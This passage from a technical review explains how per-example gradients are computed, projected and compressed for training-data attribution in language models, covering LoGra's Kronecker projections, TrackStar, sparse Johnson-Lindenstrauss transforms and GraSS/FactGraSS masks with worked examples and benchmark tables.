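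Custom GPU code can also make forming the gradient less demanding. *ZEMA* (2026) describes an optimiser that needs the squares of per-example gradients. Its kernel builds one small tile of an example's gradient at a time in the processor's registers, uses it immediately, and never writes the full per-example gradient to memory. In the paper's test, the kernel took 181 milliseconds per step but replaced a 148-millisecond multiplication that training would have needed anyway, so it added a net 33 milliseconds. Like the factors, this kernel works best with short contexts and wide layers. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, similarly compute the length of each example's gradient in the same operation as the parameter gradients, to reduce the arithmetic on sequences.

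### Choosing a route for each layer

Layers within one model may need different routes. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) shows this with VGG-11, an image classifier. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to a small patch around each position in the image, so each position corresponds to a token. The first layer has 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions but only about 1,700 weights, and its two tables would together hold 5 billion numbers. A fully connected layer near the end of the network has about 100 million weights but only one position, so its two tables hold one number each.

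Their rule is to compute the length from the factors if 2T² < N_iN_o and form the gradient otherwise. Over all of VGG-11, this takes 3.4 million numbers per image, compared with 133 million for always forming the gradients and 5.3 billion for always using the factors. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) adopts the same rule, and Wang and colleagues give it for inner products. For the 4,096-wide layer, the rule switches at about 2,900 tokens, later than the threshold of 2,048, because it compares the gradient's size with that of the temporary tables, not the factors.

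Dattri-LLM, released in September 2026, instead estimates how many multiplications each route would take for every layer and operation, and picks the route with fewer. When it saves gradients for later, it uses the storage threshold. The choice affects time and memory, but it changes the scores only through rounding.

Liu and colleagues tested the routing on the language model Pythia-410M at sequence lengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens. They used unprojected gradients, one query, batches of eight and a single A40 GPU. They compared automatic routing with two fixed settings, always forming the gradients and always using the factors. From 32 to 512 tokens, always forming the gradients took 16–50% longer than automatic routing. At 2,048 tokens, always using the factors took about 17% longer than automatic routing. Automatic routing was never more than about 2.8% slower than the faster fixed setting.

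These results fit the formulas. Pythia-410M's weight matrices are mostly between 1,024 × 1,024 and 1,024 × 4,096, so with one query the two routes should break even at roughly 500 to 800 tokens. Running times differ much less than the multiplication counts for scoring, probably because every setting has to run the model forward and backward, which takes most of the time when the score is a simple inner product. Memory differed more than time did. At 32 tokens, always forming the gradients used 4.8 times as much peak GPU memory as automatic routing. Both peaks include the model itself, so the rest of the memory must differ by a larger factor.

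Each type of layer needs its own rule for finding the factors, and Dattri-LLM has rules for linear, convolutional, embedding and normalisation layers. The outer-product formula does not apply to normalisation layers, because each of their weights scales a single feature. Their gradient has only one number per feature, so forming it takes less memory than storing the factors. For other trainable parameters, the library can capture only the gradient of the whole batch.

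### Forming only the query gradient

A third route forms the query gradient in full and leaves the training examples as factors. Let R be the query gradient of one layer, an N_o × N_i matrix. Its inner product with the training gradient Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ is

Σ_t g_tᵀ R a_t.

The software multiplies R by the activations of every token in the training batch in a single large matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently. It then takes the inner product of each resulting vector with the same token's g_t and sums these products for each example. This requires about TN_iN_o multiplications per training example, which grows with T instead of T². Forming the training gradient takes about as much arithmetic, but this method doesn't have to store a separate matrix for each training example.

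This method suits scores that include the curvature, where the software preconditions only the query gradient. EK-FAC divides each entry of the rotated gradient by a different number, so the preconditioned query gradient is generally no longer a sum of T outer products, and the software has to form it in full. This matrix can replace R, and the training factors do not change.

The advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Each new query requires another TN_iN_o multiplications per training example, but only N_iN_o if the training gradient is already in memory. At 512 tokens and 16 queries, forming each training gradient once would take about a fifteenth of the multiplications. The query gradients also take up memory. Kronfluence, a library for EK-FAC scores, always forms the query gradients and forms training gradients only on demand. When Liu and colleagues ran it on Pythia-410M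 with unprojected inner products, its peak memory rose from 11 GB with one query to 28 GB with 16. The 17 GB increase is close to the size of 15 more full single-precision gradients of the model's attention and feed-forward layers.

The formula also divides the score among the training example's tokens, since each term g_tᵀ R a_t belongs to one token position. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a query about the city where Michael Jordan went to high school and a training paragraph that names it as Wilmington. With plain inner products, the first part of the word "Wilmington" ranked second, behind the word "in". With K-FAC or EK-FAC preconditioning, it ranked first, and most of the rest of the paragraph received almost none of the score. Liu and colleagues give only a few such examples, so it is unclear how often the token scores are this easy to interpret.

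### Skipping the unused weight gradients

For each linear layer, a standard backward pass computes the derivative with respect to the layer's input and the weight gradient summed over the batch. Only the optimiser needs the summed gradient. These methods use only the factors when they score a fixed checkpoint, so the software computes the sum and then discards it.

Dattri-LLM has an optional mode that makes each linear layer's backward step return only the derivative with respect to its input. On Pythia-410M, attribution with the standard backward pass took 7–19% longer than with this mode and used up to 4.5 GB more memory. The slowdown was largest for projected inner-product scores, which add little work, and smallest for K-FAC without projection. Based only on multiplications in the linear layers, the expected slowdown is up to 50%, because the standard mode computes three products per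 weight and token and the optional mode computes two. The measured slowdown is smaller because attention, capturing the factors and scoring take time in both modes.

Kronfluence and Bergson, another attribution library, avoid the same waste by freezing the model's parameters, so the framework does not compute gradients for them. LogIX, the library of Choe and colleagues, has to compute the weight gradients of every layer it tracks. Methods that score examples during training cannot make any of these savings, because the optimiser needs the weight gradients for its next step.

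## Projecting activations and output gradients before they are combined

Exact scoring from factors suits researchers who already have their queries, because the unprojected factors of a whole corpus would take too much disk space to store. LoGra (low-rank gradient projection), which Choe and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at NeurIPS in 2025, first projects the factors to a smaller size and then combines them into a gradient small enough to store. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as projecting the full gradient with a certain kind of matrix, but LoGra never forms the full gradient.

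### One projection matrix made from two

For a single linear layer, full-gradient projection multiplies the N_oN_i entries of the weight gradient by a matrix P with k rows. A dense random P has an independent entry for every combination of row and weight. LoGra builds P from two much smaller matrices: P_a, with k_a rows and N_i columns, and P_g, with k_g rows and N_o columns. P then has k = k_a k_g rows, one for each pairing of row i of P_g with row j of P_a. For the weight in row r and column c of W, the entry of P in row (i, j) is

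P_g[i, r] × P_a[j, c].

A matrix with this structure is a Kronecker product, written P_a ⊗ P_g. The gradient of the same weight is Σ_t g_t[r] a_t[c], so full-gradient projection computes

Σ_r Σ_c P_g[i, r] P_a[j, c] Σ_t g_t[r] a_t[c].

Within each token's term, two of the four quantities depend only on r and the other two only on c. The sums therefore separate, as they did for the exact inner product:

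Σ_t (Σ_r P_g[i, r] g_t[r]) (Σ_c P_a[j, c] a_t[c]) = Σ_t (P_g g_t)[i] (P_a a_t)[j].

Writing this for all pairs (i, j) at once gives

P_g (Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ) P_aᵀ = Σ_t (P_g g_t)(P_a a_t)ᵀ.

The left side forms the weight gradient and then projects it, while the right side projects each activation and each output gradient and then sums T small outer products. The two sides are equal, so any loss of accuracy comes from the choice of P, not the order of the steps.

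*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) writes the right side as a product of matrices. The software multiplies all T activations by P_a in one operation and all T output gradients by P_g in another, then multiplies the two results together, which sums over the tokens. A batch of b examples produces b separate k_g × k_a matrices.

### A worked example

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and an example of two tokens with

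a_1 = (1, 0, 2), a_2 = (0, 1, 1), g_1 = (1, −1), g_2 = (2, 0).

Let P_a have the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and let P_g have the single row (1, 1). The projection then keeps k = 2 × 1 = 2 numbers.

To project the full gradient, we first add the two outer products. The top row of the gradient is (1, 0, 2) + (0, 2, 2) = (1, 2, 4), and the bottom row is (−1, 0, −2) + (0, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, −2). Multiplying by P_g adds the rows together, which gives (0, 2, 2). The inner products of this vector with the two rows of P_a are 0 + 2 = 2 and 2 − 2 = 0, so the projected gradient is (2, 0).

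Multiplying the flattened gradient by a single matrix P, the Kronecker product, gives the same answer. Stacking the gradient's columns gives the vector (1, −1, 2, 0, 4, −2). P has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1), and multiplying it by that vector gives (2, 0).

Projecting the factors instead gives P_a a_1 = (1, −2), P_a a_2 = (1, 0), P_g g_1 = 0 and P_g g_2 = 2. The sum of the small outer products is 0 × (1, −2) + 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0).

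The first token contributes nothing to the result, whatever its activation, because P_g maps its output gradient to zero. Every projection to fewer dimensions loses information, but when activations and output gradients are projected separately, a token's whole contribution disappears if either one is mapped to zero.

### Multiplications and memory

The savings are much larger at realistic sizes. The table uses a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an example of 512 tokens, and 64 projected dimensions per side, so k = 64 × 64 = 4,096.

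| | Forming the gradient | Projecting | Numbers in the projection matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, dense P | 8.6 billion | 69 billion | 69 billion |
| Full gradient, multiplied by P_g and P_aᵀ | 8.6 billion | 1.1 billion | 524,288 |
| Factor projection | none | 0.27 billion | 524,288 |

Forming the gradient takes 512 × 4,096 × 4,096 multiplications, and projecting it densely takes another 4,096 for each of the gradient's 16.8 million entries. Factor projection takes 64 × 4,096 multiplications for each activation and as many for each output gradient, or 0.27 billion over 512 tokens. Combining the shortened vectors adds only 2 million. In total, factor projection takes about 1/290 as many multiplications as forming the gradient and projecting it densely.

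The middle row shows that the Kronecker structure alone reduces the computation for the projection by a factor of 63, even when the software forms the full gradient first. Forming the gradient then takes most of the remaining computation, and projecting the factors first avoids this step. The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform would need only about 0.4 billion additions and subtractions for this layer, but it too requires the full gradient.

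Let p be the number of weights in a square layer, so that each side is √p wide, and let each side keep √k dimensions. A dense projection of b examples takes bkp multiplications. Factor projection takes √k × √p multiplications for each of the two vectors at each token, or 2bT√(kp) in total for b examples of T tokens each. Choe and colleagues describe this as a reduction from bkp to b√(kp), leaving out the number of tokens.

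The comparison depends on the number of tokens, because a dense projection happens once per example, after the sum over tokens, whereas factor projection happens at every token. In the layer above, the dense projection alone takes 256 times as many multiplications as factor projection at 512 tokens, and 64 times as many at 2,048. But forming the gradient also takes work at every token, so that step takes about 32 times as many multiplications as factor projection at any length.

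The projection matrices shrink even more. For this layer, a dense P would take 275 GB in single precision, while P_a and P_g together take 2 MB. A model with 8 billion parameters made up entirely of such layers would have about 477 of them. Their small matrices would take 1 GB in total, which agrees with Choe and colleagues' estimate. A dense matrix over the whole model would take 128 TB. It would reduce each example to about 4,000 numbers, while LoGra would keep 4,096 per layer, or about 2 million in total.

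### Hooks and add-on layers

One common way to add this calculation to an existing model is to use the hooks that capture a layer's factors. Liu and colleagues apply P_a and P_g inside the backward hook, so their library never accumulates the unprojected factors of many layers. Each layer has its own fixed random seed.

Choe and colleagues use a small add-on layer instead. Beside each weight matrix W, they place three matrices in a row: P_a, a k_g × k_a matrix B called the bottleneck, and the transpose of P_g. The layer's output becomes

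z_t = W a_t + P_gᵀ B P_a a_t.

They set B to zero, so the model's outputs do not change, and neither do the error signals that the backward pass sends to earlier layers. But the derivative with respect to B is generally not zero. The bottleneck's input is P_a a_t, and the gradient at its output is P_g g_t, because the backward pass multiplies g_t by the transpose of P_gᵀ. By the outer-product formula for linear layers, the gradient of B is therefore

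Σ_t (P_g g_t)(P_a a_t)ᵀ,

which is the projected gradient of W. Any framework that can compute per-example gradients can do so for B. With 64 dimensions per side, B has only 4,096 entries, so forming its gradient for each example takes little memory.

The add-on layer also shows that the projected score accounts only for parameter changes that add a matrix of the form P_gᵀBP_a to each weight matrix.

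LoGra's architecture resembles the LoRA adapters that LESS trains, but LoGra requires no training. The gradient of B is a compressed version of the gradient of the original weights. LoGra can therefore score pretraining data, which Choe and colleagues call its main advantage over LESS.

None of this requires the gradient of W, but LogIX still computes it. For the layer in the table, computing the gradient takes 8.6 billion multiplications per example, 32 times as many as the projection.

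### The two-sided projection in TracIn and TrackStar

The idea is older than LoGra. In an appendix to the TracIn paper, Garima and colleagues describe projecting a fully connected layer's gradient with two independent random matrices, one on each side, when each example has one input vector. They note that the inner product of two projected gradients is unbiased, meaning it equals the true inner product on average over random choices of the matrices. Storing the shortened input vector and output gradient separately would take less space than storing their outer product, but Garima and colleagues combine the two because fast nearest-neighbour search needs a single vector for each example.

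TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used to search 365 million pretraining examples, uses this two-sided projection, which they call equivalent to LoGra's, but rescales the gradient first. Their models were trained with Adafactor, an optimiser that, like Adam, estimates the mean square of each parameter's gradient. TrackStar divides each gradient entry by the square root of this estimate, then multiplies the resulting matrix by a random matrix on each side. As with the Adam update in LESS, the rescaling has to come before the projection, and for an arbitrary set of estimates it requires the full gradient of each layer. As described, TrackStar therefore corresponds to the middle row of the table, with small projection matrices but a full gradient.

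TrackStar also groups layers together. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Chang and colleagues join the attention gradients of every four consecutive layers into one large matrix, and do the same for the feed-forward gradients. This produces 16 matrices, and projecting each to 64 × 64 gives 65,536 numbers per example. If the gradients of four layers stand side by side as (G_1, G_2, G_3, G_4), the activation-side matrix splits into four matching parts, and the projection equals

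P_g G_1 P_a1ᵀ + P_g G_2 P_a2ᵀ + P_g G_3 P_a3ᵀ + P_g G_4 P_a4ᵀ.

The four layers therefore share the same 4,096 numbers. This takes a quarter of the space that separate projections of the same size would, but it adds noise because an inner product between two examples includes random cross-terms between different layers.

### Logging speed on an 8-billion-parameter model

Choe and colleagues measured how fast LoGra can compute and save projected gradients for Llama3-8B-Instruct on one A100 with 80 GB of memory. They call this one-time pass over the training data "logging." With one example at a time, LoGra processed 3,430 tokens per second and used 23 GB of GPU memory. With batches of 16, it processed 4,696 tokens per second and used 79 GB. When they tried TRAK and Arnoldi influence functions on models with more than a billion parameters, both ran out of memory on the same type of GPU.

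The larger batch increased the speed by only 37%, but it could not have run with full gradients. Each full gradient of this model takes 16 GB in half precision, so sixteen would take 256 GB, whereas measured memory rose by less than 4 GB per additional example. Most of that increase probably comes from the activations that any backward pass must keep, since the projected gradients take very little space.

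Factor projection probably accounts for little of the running time. At 4,696 tokens per second, the forward pass and the backward flow of error signals alone require about 75 trillion multiplications per second, around half of an A100's peak rate in half precision. Choe and colleagues report half precision for this test in their main text but TF32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits, in an appendix. The 23 GB figure fits only half precision, because the weights alone would take 32 GB in TF32. It is also too small to hold both the weights and a full set of weight gradients, so if LogIX computed those gradients in this test, it must have discarded them along the way.

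EK-FAC also needs a preparatory stage, which gathers curvature statistics in two passes. On the same model and GPU, the first pass ran at 1,740 tokens per second and used 71 GB, and the second ran at 419 tokens per second and used 80 GB. The comparison favours LoGra, but the two stages have different purposes. EK-FAC saves only statistics, which it can estimate from a sample of the data, so it has to recompute the training gradients for later queries. LoGra must log the gradients of every example it will score, but it can then reuse them, which makes scoring up to about 6,500 times faster.

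At the faster rate, logging the billion tokens of web text that Choe and colleagues scored would take about 59 GPU hours, or roughly $240 at their quoted A100 price of $4 an hour. Llama 3's 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus would take almost 890,000 GPU hours, or about $3.5 million.

The logging test may also cover only part of the model. The simplified code that Choe and colleagues provide for their language-model experiments selects only the linear layers in the feed-forward blocks. In Llama3-8B, these layers contain about 70% of the parameters. The attention layers also consist mainly of linear layers, so LoGra could include them, but this would require more computation and storage.

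### Retraining tests on small models

To check accuracy, Choe and colleagues retrained three small models many times: a three-layer network that classifies pictures of clothing, the image classifier ResNet-9, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They compared LoGra with EK-FAC, TRAK, the plain inner product of gradients, and the similarity between the model's internal representations. They left TRAK out of the GPT-2 comparison because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

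They used two measures, the LDS and a brittleness test. They computed the LDS with 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data. The brittleness test removes the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much the output changes. For each classifier, they chose 100 test images that it originally labelled correctly and counted how many it misclassified after retraining. For GPT-2, they measured the rise in perplexity (how poorly the model predicts text) on 50 test sequences.

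LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above the other methods. Choe and colleagues suggest that it did well because its small projection matrices let it keep more dimensions than TRAK, and because it computes the curvature directly from the projected gradients, without K-FAC's independence assumption. However, the comparison puts TRAK at a disadvantage. TRAK normally uses several models, but Choe and colleagues allowed every method only one final checkpoint, since that is all that is available for most language models.

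The tests also compressed the vectors less than the experiments on large models did. The projection kept 128 dimensions per side, compared with 64 for Llama3-8B. Most of GPT-2's activations are 768 numbers long, so the projection shortened them by a factor of 6. In Llama3-8B, it shortened vectors of 4,096 numbers by a factor of 64 and vectors of 14,336 by a factor of 224. LoGra's accuracy on the small models is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the large one.

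Choe and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing P_a and P_g. One uses random entries. The other resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It requires an earlier pass over the data to collect K-FAC's second-moment matrices for activations and output gradients. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues then become the rows of P_a and P_g, respectively. This keeps directions of high curvature, which already dominate a damped influence score. Arnoldi influence functions have a similar aim, but the PCA-like method needs to store only the small matrices P_a and P_g.

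PCA did better than random entries on both image classifiers but relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues attribute the GPT-2 result to their version of K-FAC, because they designed it for networks that apply each weight once per example and a transformer reuses its weights at every token. They therefore used random matrices for the large language models.

The Kronecker structure may also limit how well PCA can work. In K-FAC, each pair of eigenvectors, one from each side, has an eigenvalue equal to the product of their individual eigenvalues. Taking the top 64 eigenvectors from each side does not give the 4,096 pairs with the largest products. Suppose the eigenvalues on both sides fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. LoGra would keep the pair (64, 64), whose eigenvalue is 1/4,096, and drop the pair (1, 65), whose eigenvalue is 1/65. A dense projection could keep whichever pairs had the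 largest eigenvalues.

### Noise, normalisation layers and separate layers

Random matrices also lose accuracy when they have a Kronecker structure. The gradient of a single token is g aᵀ, and the squared length of its projection is the squared length of P_a a times that of P_g g. With 64 dimensions per side, each of these factors has a typical relative error of √(2/64), or about 18%, so their product has an error of about 25%. A dense projection of this gradient to the same 4,096 numbers has an error of only 2.2%, and one to about 32 numbers could match LoGra's accuracy.

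The difference shrinks when a gradient combines many different directions, because their errors partly cancel. If a layer's gradient has r perpendicular components of equal strength, and the projection matrices have normally distributed entries, the square of the typical relative error is

2/k + (2/k_a + 2/k_g + 2/k)/r.

With 64 dimensions per side, the error falls from 25% for r = 1 to 6.7% for r = 16 and 2.5% for r = 512, close to that of the dense projection. Real gradients are probably nearer the low-rank, noisier end of this range. Li and colleagues note in *LoRIF* that low-rank matrices often approximate a layer's gradient well, even though the gradient sums over many tokens. Errors partly cancel across layers because each layer has its own random matrices. If 96 layers contributed equally, a 25% error in each would leave an error of about 2.6% in the total.

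The method does not work for normalisation layers, because their weight gradients are not sums of outer products. Liu and colleagues' library therefore forms these gradients in full and can project them afterwards. In a model 4,096 wide, such a gradient has 4,096 entries or slightly more, about as many as the projected gradient of a linear layer, so storing it unprojected would also be practical. Embedding layers can use the method, with P_a a_t being the column of P_a for the current token.

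LoGra also treats layers separately when it computes the curvature. Llama3-8B has 96 feed-forward weight matrices, and keeping 4,096 numbers for each gives 393,216 per example. A single curvature matrix for all of these would take more than 600 GB in single precision, while 96 separate ones take 6.4 GB. The separate matrices leave out how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. EK-FAC also leaves out these interactions, while TRAK uses a single matrix for all the parameters, with far fewer dimensions. TrackStar computes one curvature matrix for each of its 16 groups of layers, so it includes interactions within a group but not between groups.

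## Masks and sparse projections

LoGra avoids forming the full gradient, but its projection matrices are dense, so every entry of an activation contributes to every entry of the shortened vector. Using a projection matrix that is almost entirely zeros takes less computation, and so does keeping only some entries of the gradient. GraSS, Hu and colleagues' method, combines the two.

### Sending each entry to a few outputs

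In a dense projection, each of the p gradient entries affects all k outputs. In the sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, each column of P has only s nonzero entries, placed in random rows and randomly set to +1/√s or −1/√s, so each gradient entry affects only s outputs. With s = 1, projecting an 8-billion-parameter gradient to 4,096 numbers takes 8 billion additions, compared with 33 trillion multiplications for a dense projection. The matrix also becomes small enough to store, at 16 GB instead of 131 TB, because each column needs only a row number and a sign, which fit in two bytes.

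Errors occur when nonzero entries collide, meaning that they go to the same output. If a vector has two equal entries and zeros everywhere else, a collision makes the two entries either add up or cancel, so the squared length comes out at twice its true value or at zero. With k = 4,096 and s = 1, this happens for one random matrix in 4,096. The typical error over all random matrices is the same as for a dense matrix of ±1 entries, at most √(2/k), but the sparse matrix concentrates it in rare, large errors. Vectors with their length spread over many entries are safer because each collision has little effect.

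*A Sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform* (2010) introduced this kind of matrix, and Kane and Nelson (2010) improved it in *Sparser Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*. They proved that, at the smallest workable k, only about a fraction ε of each column must be nonzero to give a guarantee for every possible vector. Later work showed that this is nearly optimal. For accuracy within 10% at k = 4,096, that is still hundreds of nonzeros per column, whereas Hu and colleagues usually use one.

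Freksen, Kamma and Larsen (2018), in *Fully Understanding the Hashing Trick*, showed that with one nonzero per column (s = 1), k must be at least 20,000 to keep the squared length of any vector within 10% of its original value with 99% probability. By the constants they measured, a k of 4,096 is enough if the vector's largest entry is no more than about a seventh of its length. Gradients with billions of entries probably meet this condition most of the time. Jagadeesan (2019), in *Understanding Sparse JL for Feature Hashing*, showed in theory and in experiments that s > 1 can preserve lengths significantly better, so s = 1 trades some reliability for speed.

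The sparse transform can also skip zeros in the gradient. Hu and colleagues point out that ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input, creates many of them. If a unit is inactive for an example, its row of the weight gradient is zero. Averaging over a batch would fill in most of these zeros, so only per-example gradients offer this saving. The saving is probably smaller in recent language models, which tend to use smooth activation functions. Over a long text, a unit also has to be inactive at every token for its row to be exactly zero.

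### Sparse projection on a GPU

GPUs are poorly suited to this calculation because thousands of threads add numbers to randomly chosen outputs, and whenever two threads target the same output, one has to wait. This happens more often when there are fewer outputs. Hu and colleagues wrote a GPU kernel that reduces the waiting by dividing the input among the threads. On vectors of 131,072 entries, it was faster than dense multiplication only when k was at least 256.

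*FlashSketch* (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026) changes the matrix itself to suit the hardware. It divides the inputs and outputs into blocks and connects each output block to only a few input blocks, so that one group of threads can add up an output block in fast local memory and write the result to main memory once. The kernel also generates the random positions and signs as it needs them, whereas Hu and colleagues' kernel reads them from memory. Connecting each output block to more input blocks improves accuracy but takes more time. When Dwaraknath and colleagues substituted this projection into GraSS, on a small digit classifier, it ran up to 3.2 times faster with about the same LDS.

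Their benchmarks also support the earlier caution about operation counts. When they used projections to approximate inner products, a Hadamard-based transform took on average about twice as long as a dense projection.

### Random and selective masks

A random mask keeps only k randomly chosen entries of the gradient. It needs no arithmetic, and its running time does not depend on p.

A mask's accuracy depends on how evenly the gradient's length is spread over its entries. If the entries follow a normal distribution and the mask keeps k of them, the rescaled squared length of the kept entries has a typical error of about √(2/k), as good as a dense projection. If instead 1% of the entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, the error at k = 4,096 rises from 2.2% to about 16%. The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform guards against this with a mixing step, which a mask lacks.

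Hu and colleagues also propose a selective mask, where the choice of entries to keep is learned. They give each parameter a trainable score and pass it through a sigmoid to get a weight between 0 and 1. They adjust the scores so that inner products between the weighted gradients correlate as closely as possible with those between the original gradients. A penalty on the sum of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. After training, the mask keeps the k entries with the largest weights.

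For a linear layer, the method learns one set of scores for the activations and another for the output gradients. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs then needs 8,192 scores instead of 16.8 million. Training does not need full gradients, because the inner products are computed from the activations and output gradients.

### GraSS and the gradient it still needs

GraSS first masks the gradient, keeping more than k entries but far fewer than p, and then applies the sparse transform to reduce them to k. Keeping more than k entries lets more of the gradient contribute to the result. For ResNet9, an image classifier with 4.8 million parameters, Hu and colleagues keep 32,768 entries, or 0.7% of the gradient, and project them to at most 8,192 numbers.

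This makes compression very fast, but GraSS takes the full gradient as input. The software therefore has to compute every entry, even though GraSS uses only a small fraction of them.

LoGra projects the activations and output gradients separately, using dense matrices P_a and P_g. Replacing these with sparse projections would slow the computation at LoGra's typical size of 64 numbers per side, where the sparse kernel is several times slower than dense multiplication. The kernel becomes competitive at 256 numbers per side, but that would produce 65,536 numbers per layer. The layer's curvature matrix would then have 4.3 billion entries and take 17 GB in single precision.

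### FactGraSS in three steps

FactGraSS, the version of GraSS for linear layers, avoids both problems by changing the order of the operations.

1. It masks each activation a_t and each output gradient g_t, keeping the same positions for every token and every example.
2. It multiplies the masked vectors together and sums over the tokens. This gives a small gradient, which is exactly the part of the full weight gradient in the chosen rows and columns.
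3. It flattens the small gradient and applies the sparse transform, which now has a single large output instead of two small ones.

The two-token example used earlier for LoGra has activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) and output gradients (1, −1) and (2, 0). If the masks keep the first and third entries of the activations and both entries of the output gradients, the first token contributes the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the second contributes (0, 2) and (0, 0). Their sum has the rows (1, 4) and (−1, −2), which match the first and third columns of the full gradient. A sparse projection then reduces these four numbers to two. If its random signs are +, −, +, + and its destinations are outputs 1, 2, 2 and 1, the result is (1 − 2, −4 − 1), or (−1, −5).

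FactGraSS needs fewer operations than LoGra as long as the masks are not too wide. Take a square layer with p weights, and let both methods keep √k numbers per side, or k in total. LoGra then takes on the order of √(kp) multiplications per token. Suppose that FactGraSS keeps c√k entries per side after masking. Building the small gradient then takes c²k multiplications per token, and the sparse projection adds c²k additions per example. FactGraSS has the lower count when

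c²k ≤ √(kp), which means c ≤ (p/k)^(1/4).

For the 4,096-wide layer and k = 4,096, this limit on c is 8, so each mask could keep up to 512 entries. Hu and colleagues use c = 2, which keeps 128 entries per side. This takes about 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 524,000 for LoGra's two projections. The small gradient covers one in 1,024 of the layer's weights, so the accuracy of FactGraSS depends on how well that sample represents the rest.

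### Accuracy and compression time

Hu and colleagues tested this by measuring both LDS and compression time. For ResNet9 and a Music Transformer with 13.3 million parameters, they used TRAK with ten trained models. For GPT-2, they used influence scores with a separate curvature matrix for each layer, and applied the masks and the sparse transform to each factor. The table gives the results for the largest k they tested. The baseline for the first two models is a projection they label a fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, and the baseline for GPT-2 is LoGra.

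| | ResNet9, k = 8,192 | Music Transformer, k = 8,192 | GPT-2, k = 4,096 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.424 in 0.13 s | 0.147 in 0.5 s | 0.239 in 5.6 s |
| Selective mask | 0.429 in 0.11 s | 0.159 in 0.4 s | 0.227 in 5.8 s |
| Sparse transform | 0.475 in 17 s | 0.386 in 21 s | 0.239 in 137 s |
| GraSS or FactGraSS, random mask | 0.455 in 0.40 s | 0.341 in 2.7 s | 0.236 in 6.3 s |
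| GraSS or FactGraSS, selective mask | 0.458 in 0.29 s | 0.339 in 2.7 s | 0.238 in 6.3 s |
| Baseline | 0.475 in 82 s | 0.401 in 270 s | 0.234 in 22 s |

On ResNet9, the sparse transform matched the baseline's accuracy in about a fifth of the time. GraSS with a random mask was about 200 times faster than the baseline, with an LDS about 4% lower.

Masks alone reached less than 40% of the baseline's LDS on the Music Transformer. They kept only 8,192 of its 13.3 million gradient entries, or 0.06%. GraSS did much better by masking to about 524,000 entries before projecting, but its LDS was still about 15% below the baseline's.

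On GPT-2, a random mask did as well as LoGra when it kept 4,096 entries per layer, or nearly 200,000 across the attention and feed-forward weights. With 1,024 per layer, its LDS was 0.148, compared with 0.182 for LoGra and 0.178 for FactGraSS with a random mask. The sparse transform took six times as long as LoGra, as expected for such small projections. Hu and colleagues call the success of random masks surprising and leave the explanation to future work. Learning the mask made little difference, and on GPT-2 at this size the learned mask scored slightly lower than the random one.

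Small differences in the table may be noise, because each LDS comes from models retrained on only 50 subsets. It is also unclear which projection the baseline used for the first two models. Its time on the Music Transformer rose almost linearly with k, from 101 seconds at k = 2,048 to 156 at 4,096 and 270 at 8,192. This is expected of a dense projection, whereas the work in a fast transform hardly depends on k. Hu and colleagues may therefore have timed TRAK's dense kernel, which they describe elsewhere as a fast transform.

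### Faster compression, nearly the same total time

All these times exclude running the model, which matters much more at larger scale. Hu and colleagues also ran FactGraSS and LoGra on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text, using one 96 GB GPU and batches of seven examples. They timed both the compression step alone and the whole caching stage, which also includes running the model and saving the results.

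| k = 4,096 per layer | LoGra | FactGraSS |
|---|---|---|
| Compression alone, tokens per second | 26,863 | 73,811 |
| Whole caching stage, tokens per second | 7,367 | 8,681 |
| Compression time for a billion tokens | 10.3 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Total time for a billion tokens | 37.7 hours | 32.0 hours |

FactGraSS compresses 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but it makes the whole stage only about 17% faster. Compression took roughly a quarter of the total time with LoGra, so even removing it would have made the stage only 38% faster. With FactGraSS, compression takes about an eighth of the time, and removing it would make the stage only another 13% faster.

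These times are not proportional to the number of multiplications. In a 4,096-wide layer, LoGra's projections take less than 2% as many multiplications as the forward and backward pass, yet compression took 27% of the time. FactGraSS needs about a thirtieth of LoGra's multiplications but was less than three times as fast. Moving data through memory and launching many small GPU operations probably account for most of the compression time in both methods.

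Once a method compresses gradients from the factors, the forward and backward pass takes most of the time. At these speeds, caching Llama 3's 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus would take about 566,000 GPU hours with LoGra and 480,000 with FactGraSS. Even if compression took no time, caching would still take more than 420,000 GPU hours. Any large further saving has to come from running the model more efficiently or on fewer examples.

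There is little evidence of the scores' quality at this scale. For the prompt "To improve data privacy," Hu and colleagues show a training passage about jailed journalists that mentions the privacy policies of news websites. They chose it as the most relevant of the ten highest-ranked examples, after removing outliers such as error messages, so it is weak evidence of how well the ranking works overall.

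### Why masks suit Adam

Masks have a further advantage for models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, where scores that assume plain gradient descent can be misleading. Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the same examples and model under both kinds of optimiser, and the two sets had a correlation of only 0.06, although some of the disagreement may be estimation noise.

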